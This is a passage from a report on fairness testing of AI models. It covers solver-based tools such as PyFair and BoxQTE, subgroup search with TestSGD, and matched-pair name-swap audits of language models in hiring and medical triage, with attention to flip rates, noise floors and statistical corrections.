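| 8 | high | medium | low | high |
| 9 | high | high | medium | low |

The tester runs each profile as green and as purple, which takes 18 runs. If the model treats green and purple applicants differently whenever income is low and savings are high, profile 3 will reveal it. If the model does so only when debt is also low, all nine pairs will pass, because no profile combines those three values. Covering every combination of three values would take at least 27 profiles, and covering larger combinations would take even more.

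Mamman and colleagues describe CGFT, a tool that replaces the random global search in Aequitas with combinatorial testing, which gives the local search more varied starting points. It also lets the tester state exactly which combinations of input values the test covered, which neither a random nor a guided search does. However, the tester did not draw these profiles at random, so the share that flip is not an estimate of the flip rate.

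### Proving that no flip exists

Sampling can't rule out a flip among untested inputs, but a solver can, because it takes a list of mathematical conditions and either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that none exist.

PyFair, the tool in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, joins two copies of a neural network, as *CertiFair* does. The copies share every input except the sensitive attributes. In the networks it tests, each hidden neuron either passes its value on or outputs zero. For any one combination of these neuron states, called a path, the network reduces to linear arithmetic. PyFair runs one pair of inputs, records the path, and uses a solver to find a pair that takes a different path. If the two copies reach different decisions, PyFair has found a flip. If it checks every path without finding one, no flip exists.

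The researchers also tried a simpler search, which starts from a real record and uses the solver to look for a value of the sensitive attribute that flips the decision. It found flips in 23 of 25 benchmark networks, while Fairify, the older verification tool, found them in 19. In four of the 23 networks, flips were so rare that the researchers had found none when they changed people's ages at random in samples of 100 records over 100 rounds. The solver search took ten hours for one of these four.

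Proving fairness was much harder than finding flips. The researchers made five networks certain to be fair by setting every connection from the age input to zero, so that age could not affect the decision. PyFair proved this for two of them within its 30-minute limit, one in 40 seconds and the other with two seconds left. It reached no conclusion about the other three, although inspecting their connections is enough to see that age has no effect.

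A proof also covers only what the tester described to the solver. If the tester doesn't specify which values a field allows, the solver may report a flip between applications that could not exist. The proof also may not account for rounding errors in the software that runs the real network.

### Measuring the whole region of flips

Zhao and colleagues' tool, BoxQTE, calculates the exact share of possible inputs whose prediction flips, rather than only finding a flip or proving that none exists. It works on tree ensembles, which add up or average the results of many decision trees. Each tree splits inputs by a series of conditions such as "income is below 45,000", so the trees together divide the input space into rectangular boxes, and every input in a box gets the same prediction.

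Suppose one box contains green applicants with incomes from 40,000 to 50,000 and savings from 10,000 to 20,000, all of whom the model approves. Another box contains purple applicants with incomes from 30,000 to 45,000 and savings from 15,000 to 20,000, all of whom it refuses. The boxes overlap for incomes from 40,000 to 45,000 and savings from 15,000 to 20,000, so changing any applicant in that range from green to purple changes the decision from approval to refusal. BoxQTE uses a solver to find such pairs of boxes, then measures how much of the input space the overlaps fill.

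It can also give a partial answer before it finishes. If it has checked a share c of the input space and found that a share s of the whole space flips, then

s ≤ true share of flips ≤ s + (1 − c),

because the unchecked part might contain no flips or nothing else. After checking 80% of the space and finding flips in 6%, for instance, BoxQTE would report a share between 6% and 26%.

BoxQTE finished all 25 of its tasks on models with 50 small trees, in an average of 131 seconds. Some tasks allowed the other numeric fields to differ by up to a tenth of their range, which comes closer to the distance-based definition of Dwork and colleagues. Larger models would take much longer, because the number of boxes typically grows exponentially with ensemble size.

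These results also show why a count of flips is not a rate. After measuring the region of flips, BoxQTE drew up to a million inputs from it and counted the distinct ones:

| Model | Sensitive attribute | Share of possible inputs that flip | Flips from BoxQTE | Most flips from another tool in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | Age | 0.04% | 999,987 | 1,930 |
| COMPAS | Gender | 1.46% | 8,118 | 3,793 |
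| Bank marketing | Age | 8.17% | 1,000,000 | 155,892 |

The credit model scored 0.9996 on fairness, meaning that changing the age has no effect on the model's output for 99.96% of possible inputs. BoxQTE still produced 999,987 failing inputs in 31.7 seconds, because the other 0.04% of a very large input space contains a great many inputs and the tool drew only from that part. The COMPAS model fails on a share of inputs more than 30 times as high, but BoxQTE found less than a hundredth as many failing inputs for it. The COMPAS data has only six fields, so the input space is much smaller and the tool probably ran out of distinct failing inputs.

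The score gives every possible input equal weight, so the model could still treat a large share of real applicants differently because of their age if they fall within the 0.04%.

For a model trained on census data, BoxQTE proved in less than a tenth of a second that changing race or gender never changes the prediction. It was probably this fast because none of the model's trees uses either attribute. Like the savings model, the census model could still have a large gap between groups.

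### Discrimination clusters

Akash and colleagues count the distinct outcomes that the versions of an input receive, and call a set of versions with several distinct outcomes a discrimination cluster. Their tool, HyFair, combines a solver with a random search to look for the largest clusters.

The solver first finds an ordinary flip. The search then moves through other inputs and counts the different outcomes at each one. It usually moves towards inputs with more outcomes, but sometimes accepts one with fewer to avoid getting stuck. If the search stops making progress, the solver supplies a new starting point.

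Akash and colleagues' solver found more flips than Fairify on 17 of the 20 neural networks they tested. They observed that Fairify's solver tends to return flips that lie close together, whereas theirs returns flips from different parts of the input space. Two tools can therefore find the same number of flips but cover very different amounts of the input space.

HyFair also describes where the largest clusters occur. It makes small changes to an input with many outcomes, labels each changed input as having many or few outcomes, and trains a decision tree to tell the two groups apart. For one census network, the description covers unmarried people who work roughly 39 to 64 hours a week, have limited capital gains, and come from certain countries and types of employment. A company can judge who is affected by counting how many of its own customers fit the description. After Akash and colleagues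 retrained that network using these descriptions, the search found about 770 flips, down from 2,245.

They also wrongly describe two of the 20 networks as certified fair. Their solver found no flips in either network, but Fairify found flips in both in the same comparison. A developer who relies on a solver's result should check it with a second method, even a simple random search.

### How subgroups multiply

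The coverage of a diverse set depends on which groups the tester compares. With two sexes, five races and ten age brackets, there are 17 groups defined by one attribute, 80 defined by two and 100 defined by all three, or 197 in total. If a group can also combine several races or span several neighbouring age brackets, the total rises to 5,114.

With so many groups, a tool can examine only some of them. Themis narrows the set by pruning, but most other generators do not address the problem. Of the 20 studies of search-based fairness testing that Mamman and colleagues reviewed, only two concern group fairness.

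One of the two is TestSGD. Zhang and Wang (2022), in *TESTSGD*, designed it to find subgroups that a developer would not have thought of checking. It works as follows:

1. Write rules for each sensitive attribute, such as "race is Asian or black" or "age is from 40 to 59".
2. Combine rules for different attributes, and keep only combinations that match at least 5% of the training records.
3. For each combination, create at least 1,000 inputs that match it and 1,000 that do not.
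4. Run the model, calculate the rate of one chosen outcome on each side, and continue adding inputs until the margin of error for the gap is at most 5 points.
5. Rank the combinations by the size of the gap.

On census data, the 5% minimum left 880 combinations to test, which took about 15 minutes.

TestSGD creates its extra inputs from real records. It picks a record that matches the rules and slightly changes one field that isn't a sensitive attribute, such as by 1 for a whole number. The new inputs therefore stay close to the real data, unlike those of Themis, which draws every field independently. But they don't represent any new people. The German credit data in this experiment has 600 records, so a group at the 5% minimum has about 30 members, and a thousand inputs based on them still reflect only those 30 people's finances.

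### The error bound and the 60.7% gap

If p is the share of matching inputs that receive the outcome, q is the share of the others, and n is the number of inputs on each side, TestSGD calculates the margin of error as

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) + 1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/n).

In one of Zhang and Wang's examples, a model predicts a high income for 28.3% of white men aged 40 to 59 and for 9.1% of everyone else, a gap of 19.2 points. With 1,000 inputs from each group, the margins of error for the two rates are 2.8 and 1.8 points, which add up to a margin of 4.6 points for the gap. Each rate's margin holds with 95% confidence, so both hold together with a confidence of 0.95², or 90.25%.

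This bound is cautious, because the error would reach 4.6 points only if both estimates were wrong by their full margins in opposite directions. The usual formula, the square root of the sum of the squared margins, gives 3.3 points at 95% confidence. Neither figure accounts for the small number of real people behind the inputs, or for the hundreds of combinations that TestSGD compares before reporting the largest gap.

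In Zhang and Wang's most striking example, a model uses data on almost 2,000 American communities to predict whether a community has a high rate of violent crime. TestSGD searched 13,282 combinations in about eight hours and found the largest gap in predictions for communities that, on Zhang and Wang's reading of the data, are at most 80% white and have at least 40% of women divorced. The model predicted high crime for 83.8% of these communities and 23.2% of the others, a gap they report as 60.7%.

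Each input here is a whole community, so the result does not show that the model treats any individual differently because of race. The result is also a gap in predictions, not in errors. A city using such predictions to decide where to send police would need to compare error rates to tell whether the model exaggerates a real difference in crime.

Closing a gap can also make a group worse off. A model trained on COMPAS records labelled 20.7% of men over 40 who were Hispanic or of "other" race as high risk, compared with 83.1% of everyone else. Zhang and Wang retrained it and reduced the gap from 62.4 percentage points to 4.2, which they report as the greatest improvement in their experiments. But the retrained model labelled 80.9% of those men as high risk, and 85.1% of everyone else. Zhang and Wang measured the improvement only for the same combination of rules, so a new gap could have opened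 under a different combination.

### What the minimum group size excludes

The 5% minimum prevents TestSGD from reporting a large gap based on a handful of people. But it also means that TestSGD never examines a minority that makes up 4% of the data as a group of its own. Zhang and Wang varied the minimum on a model that predicts whether law students will pass the bar exam:

| Minimum group size | Combinations tested | Group with the largest gap | Gap |
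|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 59 | Black men | 16.3 points |
| 5% | 17 | Asian or black men | 15.0 points |
| 10% | 16 | Asian or white men | 1.0 point |

At a minimum of 5%, black men appear only in combination with Asian men, presumably because there are too few black men to qualify alone. At 10%, even the combined group is too small, and the largest gap a tester would see is 1 point. The model is the same in every row. For the COMPAS model, a minimum of 20% left no combinations to test.

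A lower minimum group size would include more minorities, but many of the added groups would be too small for a reliable comparison. Zhang and Wang suggest that lawmakers should probably decide what minimum is reasonable. A tester can list the groups below any chosen minimum as untested.

The minimum size also applies only to the group that matches the rules, not to the group it is compared with. On bank marketing data, the largest gap TestSGD found was 38 points, between people aged 10 to 89 and people aged 90 or older, who are probably few among a bank's customers. Requiring a minimum size for both groups would avoid such results.

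### What would count as enough testing

Testers of ordinary software use adequacy criteria to decide when they have tested enough. A common one is that the tests run every line of the program. Researchers have proposed a similar measure for neural networks called neuron coverage, the share of neurons that the tests activate. But a tester could activate every neuron without comparing a green applicant with a purple one, so neuron coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly the tests check fairness.

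The number of pairs a bank needs depends on what it wants to claim. To claim that race never changes a decision, it needs a proof that covers every valid input. To claim that fewer than one customer in 1,000 would get a different decision, with 95% confidence, it needs about 3,000 random pairs without a flip. The pairs must come from its actual customers, and the model's answers must not vary between runs. Combinatorial sampling supports a claim in between, such as that no flip occurred in a set of tests that included every combination of two values. The bank cannot use the number of flips found to decide when to stop testing, because a longer search will usually find more.

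For a diverse set, the bank could list the subgroups that matter before the test begins and decide how large a gap it needs to detect in each. The test is complete when every subgroup on the list has enough members to detect that gap, or when the bank has reported which ones do not. Even a set balanced by race and sex can still leave out people the list does not mention. Barcomb and colleagues give the example of speech and text models that often misunderstand dialects because nobody included those dialects in the test data.

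Researchers rarely judge their tools by how much of the input space or the population they cover. Mamman and colleagues found that studies of individual fairness mostly report how many test cases a tool generates, what proportion of them are discriminatory and how long it takes, all of which measure the efficiency of the search. BoxQTE's bounds do measure coverage of the input space, but only for tree ensembles of moderate size.

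Barcomb and colleagues argue that fairness testing needs its own adequacy criteria, and that affected communities should help define them. Neither they nor Mamman and colleagues name a measure that the field has accepted. Barcomb and colleagues also oppose reducing adequacy to a single number, because a mistake that looks trivial in the results may seriously harm someone who is already disadvantaged. Their argument applies especially to average rates, in which a wrongly refused loan counts the same whether or not the applicant has other options.

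## Sets made of matched pairs in audits of language models

Audits of language models usually combine matched pairs with demographically diverse sets. The auditor writes thousands of matched pairs covering many jobs or medical cases. The outcome can flip within any single pair, and the difference between the groups' average outcomes over the whole set is the group gap. Because every application or case appears once for each group, the gap equals (b − c) divided by the number of pairs, where b and c are the numbers of pairs that flip in each direction.

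The variety of jobs or cases matters because a model may react to a name in some and not in others. Testing a thousand pairs for one vacancy would show only how the model responds to names for that vacancy.

### Field experiments with fictitious résumés

The design comes from labour economics. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés, randomly assigning each a white-sounding or African American-sounding name. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. According to NBER's *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*, applicants with white-sounding names had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and those with African American-sounding names about 15.

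An employer would probably notice two identical résumés with different names, so each résumé went to an employer under only one name. Nobody knows what the same employer would have done with the other name. Such an experiment measures a gap between groups but can't identify which individual decisions would have changed with the name.

Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American employers. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. Men and women did equally well on average, but that average hid variation between companies. Some favoured men and others favoured women, so the gender gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across companies.

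### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs

An audit can give a language model the same résumé under two names, because the model's answer to one request does not affect its answer to the next. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used this method to audit 14 models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* They invented four candidates for each of 6,006 real American job postings, or 24,024 candidates in total. Each candidate had two versions, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively white name, with the same education, work history, age and gender. The prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview.

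GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, advanced only the white version in 953 pairs and only the Black version in 443. The gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 points in favour of white names, and the flip rate is (953 + 443)/24,024, or 5.8%. The model advanced 91% of all candidates, so a 2-point gap has little effect on the number advanced, but it rejected the Black versions about a quarter more often than the white ones.

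These are the results for GPT-3.5-turbo and five later models. A negative gap favours Black names.

| Model | Only white version advanced | Only Black version advanced | Gap (points) | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b (2025) | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | 7.4% |
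| Gemma-4-31B (2026) | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | 2.3% |
| GLM-5.1 (2026) | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | 5.9% |

Of the 13 models released after 2023, seven favoured Black names by a margin that was still statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the other six showed no clear gap. The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models in that test favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

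Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in how companies train models to behave reversed the earlier bias. That may be right, but the audit includes only one model from 2023, so it is better evidence about the later models than about a trend between generations.

### Flips without a gap

Gemma-4-31B had the fewest flips, but still had 547. GPT-oss-120b had 2,803 flips but almost no gap. Because it advanced only 13% of candidates, those flips affected a large share of its callbacks. Of the candidates it advanced under one name, it rejected more than 40% under the other, compared with about 2% for Gemma-4-31B.

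A flip can have at least three causes. The model may give different answers to the same input from one run to the next. It may react to a particular name, such as Emily, regardless of the race the name suggests. Or it may react to race but favour Black candidates for some jobs and white candidates for others, so the effects cancel out.

Gao and colleagues set the temperature to zero and describe the answers as deterministic. However, Bellibatlu and colleagues found that a model they accessed over the internet sometimes changed its answer even at that setting. Gao and colleagues report no repeat runs, so their audit can't show how many of the flips are random.

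GPT-oss-120b advanced 13% of candidates in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although both used the same postings and the same prompt. Different names can hardly explain such a large gap. The two runs probably differed in some other, unreported way, so the 2,803 flips should be interpreted with particular caution.

Running each input twice would reveal only random variation. To detect a reaction to particular names, the auditor also has to swap names within one group, such as by replacing Emily with Allison or Lakisha with Tamika. If these swaps flip as many outputs as replacing Emily with Lakisha does, race probably explains few of the flips.

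The formula relating the flip rate to the instability floor makes this comparison exact. For one application, let p now be the chance of approval under a randomly chosen white name and q the chance under a randomly chosen Black name. The flip rate between groups is then the average flip rate within groups plus (p − q)², the square of the effect of race. The flip rates within groups already include random variation between runs.

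Suppose GPT-oss-120b flipped 4% of same-race pairs. The remaining 7.7 points of its 11.7% flip rate would imply that race typically changes the chance of approval by about 28 points, in directions that cancel out. If it flipped 11.5% of same-race pairs, the remaining 0.2 points would imply a typical effect of about 4 points. The published counts are consistent with both possibilities.

### Swapping names within a group

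The particular name seems to matter little to human employers. *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023) compared 76 first names from a field experiment and found no significant differences in employers' reply rates among names of the same race and sex. Race and sex accounted for nearly all the variation in those rates. But these results are averages over many employers, and a language model might behave differently.

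In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested whether models rate the urgency of an emergency patient's case differently when the patient's gender changes. They took 9,346 cases from a Boston hospital's records and added invented first names. The second version of each case changed the patient's gender and replaced the name with one typical of the new gender and the same race. The models rated urgency on a five-level scale, and a pair counted as a flip if the two ratings differed.

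DeepSeek-V3.1 flipped 12.0% of these pairs. It still flipped 9.9% when only the name changed and the race and gender stayed the same, as from Keisha to Aaliyah, so changing the gender as well added only about 2 percentage points.

The flips in the same-gender name swaps did not favor either direction. In the full swap, however, the model rated the female version as less urgent in about 8.2% of pairs and the male version in about 3.8%. For chest pain, it rated the female version as less urgent in 91 pairs and the male version in 10. Gender probably caused few of DeepSeek's flips, but there is strong evidence that its effect disadvantaged women.

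Young and Matthews also ran every case with the name, age and gender removed, to see whether this would reduce bias. The results can also be used to estimate random variation. Without those details, both members of a pair should contain exactly the same text, so any remaining flips should be random.

| Model | Flip rate, name and gender swapped | Flip rate, name, age and gender removed | Flips against women per flip against men, after the swap |
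|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

On this reading, almost all of Gemini's flips came from the swap, while DeepSeek and Mistral would have flipped about as often without one. The second column is only a rough floor, because removing a patient's age makes a case harder to judge and could make the answers less stable. DeepSeek had the strongest bias against women, but its flip rate was only 0.1 points above its apparent floor, so an auditor who looked only at flip rates would have missed the bias.

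A control can also be unreliable if it is run differently from the original test. Gemini gave different answers in 18.5% of pairs when only the name changed, compared with 11.7% when both name and gender changed. The researchers had run the original cases through one online service and the name-only versions through another, so much of the 18.5% may come from differences between the services. When the same inputs were run twice through the second service, the answers differed in only 2 of 499 cases, but that does not measure differences between services.

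### How many names per group

An audit that uses one name for each group can't separate the effect of the group from the effect of the name. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* used two names for each combination of race and sex, and found that Google's Gemma 3 12B rated the pain of every other group slightly higher than that of white men. Nearly all of the difference came from one of the two white men, Greg Baker. Other patients' ratings were 0.13 points higher than his on a scale from 0 to 10, but differed from those of the other white man, Todd Walsh, by 0.01 points. If Greg Baker had been the only white man in the audit, the effect of his name would have looked like an effect of race and sex.

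Random variation alone tends to widen the gap between the highest and lowest scores as more names are tested. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) report that they found this problem in their own earlier draft. They had given each profile six names, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores was about 2.4 times the difference between two runs of one name. They took this ratio for a substantial disparity. But if the noise is normally distributed, the gap between the highest and lowest of six values is on average 2.25 times the gap between two values, so noise alone would have produced almost all of the ratio. The correct baseline is the gap between the highest and lowest scores in six runs of the same name.

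After the correction, Morla and colleagues still found a consistent difference in four of their hiring tests, and white male names scored lowest in each. The effect was small, between 0.16 and 0.31 times the standard deviation between runs.

Names also differ in how common they are. Language models read text in fragments and often split a rare name into several. In *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026), an audit of search systems, 44 of 60 names were split this way. The audit's 120 name pairs therefore include pairs within one group and pairs matched by frequency, as well as pairs that cross race or gender. These controls can reveal whether a system reacts to rare names in general.

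Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, used repeated runs as their baseline. Four models wrote nearly a million summaries of invented résumés, with eight names per résumé and two runs per name. The factual sentences stayed largely stable, while the sentence assessing the candidate varied more. When a language model used the summaries to make simulated hiring decisions, some decisions changed with the name but no group consistently gained, which Nghiem and colleagues call symmetric instability. But each résumé had only one name from each combination of race and gender, so comparing its versions can't show whether the models reacted to race and gender or just to a different name.

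A flip can matter to an applicant even when it has nothing to do with race. If a model selects Emily for an interview but not Allison, and their résumés are otherwise identical, its decision is arbitrary. The within-group control only shows that an auditor should not call the difference racial discrimination.

### Names, dialect and other cues

Most of these audits signal an applicant's race only through a name, which also suggests social class, and assume that other signs of race would have the same effect. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested that assumption with 14.8 million prompts asking three models for medical, salary or legal advice. The prompts conveyed the user's race through a first name, African American dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit label such as "Black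 male".

For each prompt, the researchers measured how far the cue moved the answer from the one the model gave without any cue. They then calculated the correlation between these shifts, where 1 is perfect agreement. The shifts for Black and white users had a correlation of 0.98 when the type of cue was the same, but shifts for the same group had a correlation of only 0.66 when the type of cue differed. The type of cue therefore affected the answers more than the race it conveyed.

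The choice of cue also affected the measured gap. Names and earlier conversations mostly produced little or no difference between Black and white users, while dialect and explicit labels often produced one. For legal advice from GPT-5.2, some cues suggested that the model favoured Black users and others that it favoured white users, so an auditor who used only one cue could have reached either conclusion, depending on the cue.

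Using a different list of names made almost no difference, with a correlation of about 0.99. Tonneau and colleagues attribute the differences between types of cue partly to how strongly each cue signals race to the model and partly to other features that come with it. For example, changing the dialect rewrites the user's question, so the two prompts in a pair differ in wording and in the race they suggest. Names are a sensible choice for an audit of résumé screening because real résumés contain them, but the result may not apply to a chatbot whose users write in different dialects.

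In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) changed several cues at once. They turned each of 2,484 résumés into 12 versions, a male and a female one for each of six racial or ethnic groups. They kept the candidate's qualifications and previous jobs the same but changed the name, title, pronouns and some of the description. In one pair, the woman was an "understanding" professional and "people manager", while the man was a "technical" professional and "technical lead". Five models estimated a salary for each version, first as an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior human resources expert. The average estimate was higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

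A recruiter could reasonably pay a technical lead more than a people manager, so this gap alone does not show that the models reacted to gender. Keita and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment on 300 résumés with four of the models, giving both versions of each résumé the same description. A male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of the models when they acted as ordinary recruiters, but in only one when they acted as a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap, and the description accounted for the rest.

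Both this audit and the one by Gao and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini. The model estimated salaries $899 higher for men but was 1.85 points more likely to give women a phone interview. The audits used different résumés, cues and questions, so these results don't contradict each other, but they show that a single audit can establish little about whether a model favours men or women in general.

Removing names from résumés does not remove every demographic cue. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) gave 18 models anonymised résumés in which the only such cues were subtle social and cultural markers. The models ranked eight demographic groups in similar orders, with agreement between 0.42 and 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1.

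An audit can also usefully compare demographic cues with other details that should be irrelevant. In *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026), which covers ten kinds of decision, demographic changes flipped 2.2% of decisions and cues of authority flipped 5.8%.

### Audits in which no difference survived correction

The pain-management audit tested 17 models in 24 configurations, which varied settings such as whether reasoning was switched on. It collected 58,080 responses and compared those for white men with those for seven other combinations of race and sex. None of the 1,386 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. When the researchers corrected within each configuration separately, six remained significant, all showing a higher pain rating or more opioids for a Black patient than for a white man.

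In the study, no group's average pain rating on 50 cases written by clinicians differed from that of white men by more than 0.17 points out of 10. The results for offering opioids were less precise and could not rule out differences of up to about 16 percentage points.

Part of the study used only six cases. A model can answer each case hundreds of times, but this adds no new cases, so an audit with thousands of responses can still be too small. Even if all six cases differ in the same direction, a two-sided test gives a p-value of 2/64, or 0.031, which is not significant after correction for seven comparisons.

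The cases must also not contain an answer that the model can copy. In a pilot for *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, each case stated the patient's own pain rating, and the models repeated it in 61% to 100% of responses. The paper excluded these results from its main tests because a copied number could not reveal bias.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether a finding from a study of charitable aid could be replicated in hiring, lending and medical triage. In the earlier study, models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but ranked some of those applicants lower when comparing several requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran preregistered their main test, meaning that they specified it before collecting any data. This stops researchers from choosing the analysis that gives the most striking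 result.

They gave 12 profiles in each field 40 different names and sent 40,726 requests to five models. The models rated each applicant, made a yes-or-no decision and ranked applicants in groups of four. Four demographic groups, three fields and three types of question gave 36 planned comparisons. None was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the reversal did not appear. In hiring, the gap in yes-or-no decisions was −0.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 0.2.

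Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial differences to the triage rankings to test what their method could detect. They recovered 0.48 positions of an added difference of 0.50, but could not reliably distinguish an added difference of 0.10 from zero. Their ranking results are therefore good evidence against large differences but not against small ones.

The hiring result is hard to reconcile with the advantage of about one point that Gao and colleagues found for Black names in several models. Both audits included one of those models, Qwen3.5-397B. But Vohra and Ravikiran averaged over five models and used 12 hiring profiles, while Gao and colleagues reported each model separately and used 6,006 postings. A gap in one model, or in certain jobs, could disappear in the average.

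The ranking test shows a weakness of using otherwise identical applications. The models always ranked four applications equally when only the names differed. They did the same when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties don't show how the models treat race in particular. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models an open-ended question about the purpose of such requests, the models described them as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time.

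The researchers therefore disguised the test by giving the four applicants profiles of different quality. Across the set, each race appeared equally often at every level of quality and in every position on the list. The model never received matched applications together, but the researchers could still compare the groups fairly. In a control version, every name came from the same race and gender, and the researchers divided the names into made-up groups, so any gap between these groups would be a false alarm.

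Being first on the list improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 positions. That was about twice the largest demographic effect in the same rankings, although the difference between the two was not statistically clear. If an auditor always listed white applicants first, they could mistake the effect of list order for a racial gap.

Vohra and Ravikiran also made this kind of mistake in one of their checks. When they reworded the instructions, applicants with Black names seemed to lose 0.32 rating points, but those names were on weaker applications. Comparing names on the same applications reduced the difference to 0.01 points.

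### Real applicants, their résumés and error rates

A set of matched pairs can contain thousands of names and still not represent any employer's applicants. Gao and colleagues gave every posting four candidates, but some real jobs attract many more applicants than others. If a model favours white names only in the most popular jobs, the average over postings will understate how many people are affected.

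The set also removes any difference between the groups' real résumés, so it can't detect a feature effect like that of the savings model. For example, a screening model might reject everyone who has been out of work for a year. If being out of work that long is more common among a company's Black applicants, the model would select fewer of them for interviews, but the audit would show no flips and no group gap.

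Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California allowed class-action claims to proceed against Workday, a maker of recruitment software, alleging discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. An audit with invented résumés could show whether the software reacts to names. But the number of real applicants it rejected also depends on what their résumés contained, and this difference could matter in court.

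Most of these audits don't measure error rates either, because invented candidates have no record of how well they did the job. GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 points may mean that it rejected good Black candidates or that it advanced weak white ones. An employer would need to know which to correct the gap.

One solution is to decide in advance who is qualified. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the staffing company ManpowerGroup, did this in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*. They generated 100 candidates, some suited to a job and some not, and added demographic details to copies of each. They could then check whether a detail moved a suitable candidate off the shortlist or an unsuitable one onto it. They found no gap in these error rates beyond their tolerance, but 100 candidates can reveal only large gaps. The labels also record whether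 a program generated each résumé to be suitable or unsuitable, and real suitability may be harder to judge.

Another solution is to build the pairs from real records with known outcomes, as Young and Matthews did. At each urgency level DeepSeek-V3.1 assigned, hospital admission rates for female and male cases differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. The model looked fair by this group measure, even though its flips went against women about twice as often as against men. The flips lowered the female version's urgency in a net total of about 4% of pairs, which is probably too few to change the admission rates much.

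A sample of real records can still have an unrealistic mix of patients. Young and Matthews deliberately balanced their sample across urgency levels, so the most urgent cases made up 16.8% of it, compared with 5.9% at the hospital. They would have to reweight their results to estimate how many of the hospital's patients a biased model would affect.
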